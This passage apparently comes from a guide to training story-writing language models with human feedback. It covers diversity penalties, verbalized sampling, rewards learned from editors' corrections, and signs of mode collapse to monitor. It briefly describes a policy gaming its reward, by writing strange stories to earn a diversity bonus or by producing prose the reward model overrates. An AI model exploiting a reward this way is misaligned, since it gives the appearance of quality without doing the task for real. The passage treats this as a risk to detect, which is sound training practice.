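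New human judgements can correct faults that appear only after training. Raters who compared early drafts may never have seen two stories full of serpents made of smoke, so the reward model had no comparisons from which to learn that repeating the image makes a story worse. In the project that produced HH-RLHF, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback and reported that this improved both the data and the models. For stories, raters who have read hundreds of the policy's outputs will notice repetition, but at least some raters should be new, to show how a first-time user would react.

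Repetition across stories needs a different reward, because a score for one story cannot detect it. A developer can have the policy write several stories for each prompt and subtract a diversity term:

reward = score − λ × average similarity to the other stories

With a λ of 2, a story that scores 5 and has a similarity of 0.9 to the others earns 3.2, while a story that scores 4.5 and has a similarity of 0.3 earns 3.9. If λ is too large, the policy can earn reward by writing strange stories. A similarity measure based on words would also count the same plot in new words as variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains the policy with explicit labels for different modes of answering, so that each label leads to a different kind of response.

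Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues ask for several answers along with their probabilities, which they call verbalized sampling. Compared with an ordinary request, this raised their diversity score across about ten models from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. People also rated the stories as more varied, at 3.06 on a four-point scale against 2.74 for ordinary requests. But most of the gain for jokes came from simply asking for five, which scored 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers, though it tested this on questions, not stories.

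### Learning from an editor's corrections

Rewards can also come from experts' edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* uses 1,282 paragraphs that AI models wrote and professional writers corrected, with quality scores for each paragraph before and after editing. A draft and its edited version share most of their words, and the difference is the clichés, needless explanations and overwrought phrases that the editor removed.

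The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and scores. They also trained language models to edit in the same way, by finding a weak phrase, writing a replacement and substituting it in the draft. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, the language model produced 20 edited versions. The researchers removed any that scored below the draft, then showed nine professional writers the draft, a random edited version and the one with the highest score.

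Three writers ranked each set. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits rather than from the editing itself. Writers also agreed with the scores more often when the gap between them was larger. They preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less on a scale from 1 to 10, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

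This is one of the more encouraging results for rewards based on taste, but it involved only mild optimisation against the reward model. The researchers used the reward model to choose among 20 versions, not to train a policy. The best of 20 scores is on average only 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Reinforcement learning could go much further and produce prose that the reward model overrates. The nine judges came through leading American writing programmes, and the reward model did no better than guessing on judgements by ordinary chatbot users.

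Correcting phrases also doesn't change the plot. Russell and colleagues applied a similar editing method to 278 stories by Gemini. Their program, which ignores style, scored 95.5% at telling the stories from human ones before the edits and 93.9% after. An editor can remove a phrase like "bruised-pearl sky" and still leave a story in which a bear walks to the beach, makes a friend and explains what friendship means. To change the plot, experts would have to edit outlines as well as sentences.

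### What to monitor during a run

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking three signs of collapse. The first is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's next words are. The second is the unique n-gram ratio, the share of short word sequences that are not repeats. The third is the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the policy is probably converging on a few answers.

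These measures are cheap to compute but may miss a recurring plot, so a developer should also read the stories and count what recurs. One practical method is to have each saved copy of the policy write 100 stories from the same bear prompt, and to compare the results:

| What to track | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, alongside readers' blind choices between old and new stories | The reward rises while readers increasingly choose the old stories | Faults that appear only after reading many stories |
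| KL from the starting model | A sudden rise, or a rise with no gain among readers | Harmful changes that need little drift |
| Entropy, unique n-grams and width of rewards | All three fall | The same plot in different words |
| Length, similes and stock words such as "whisper" | A steady increase from one copy to the next | Tricks nobody thought to count |
| Endings, names and turns of plot | One ending appears in 70 stories instead of 20 | Sameness of tone |

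The developer should supplement blind comparisons of single stories with another human check, such as giving each reader ten stories from the old policy and ten from the new one and asking which set they would rather keep. A reader who likes every new story on its own may notice by the fourth that the seal always gives the bear a shell.
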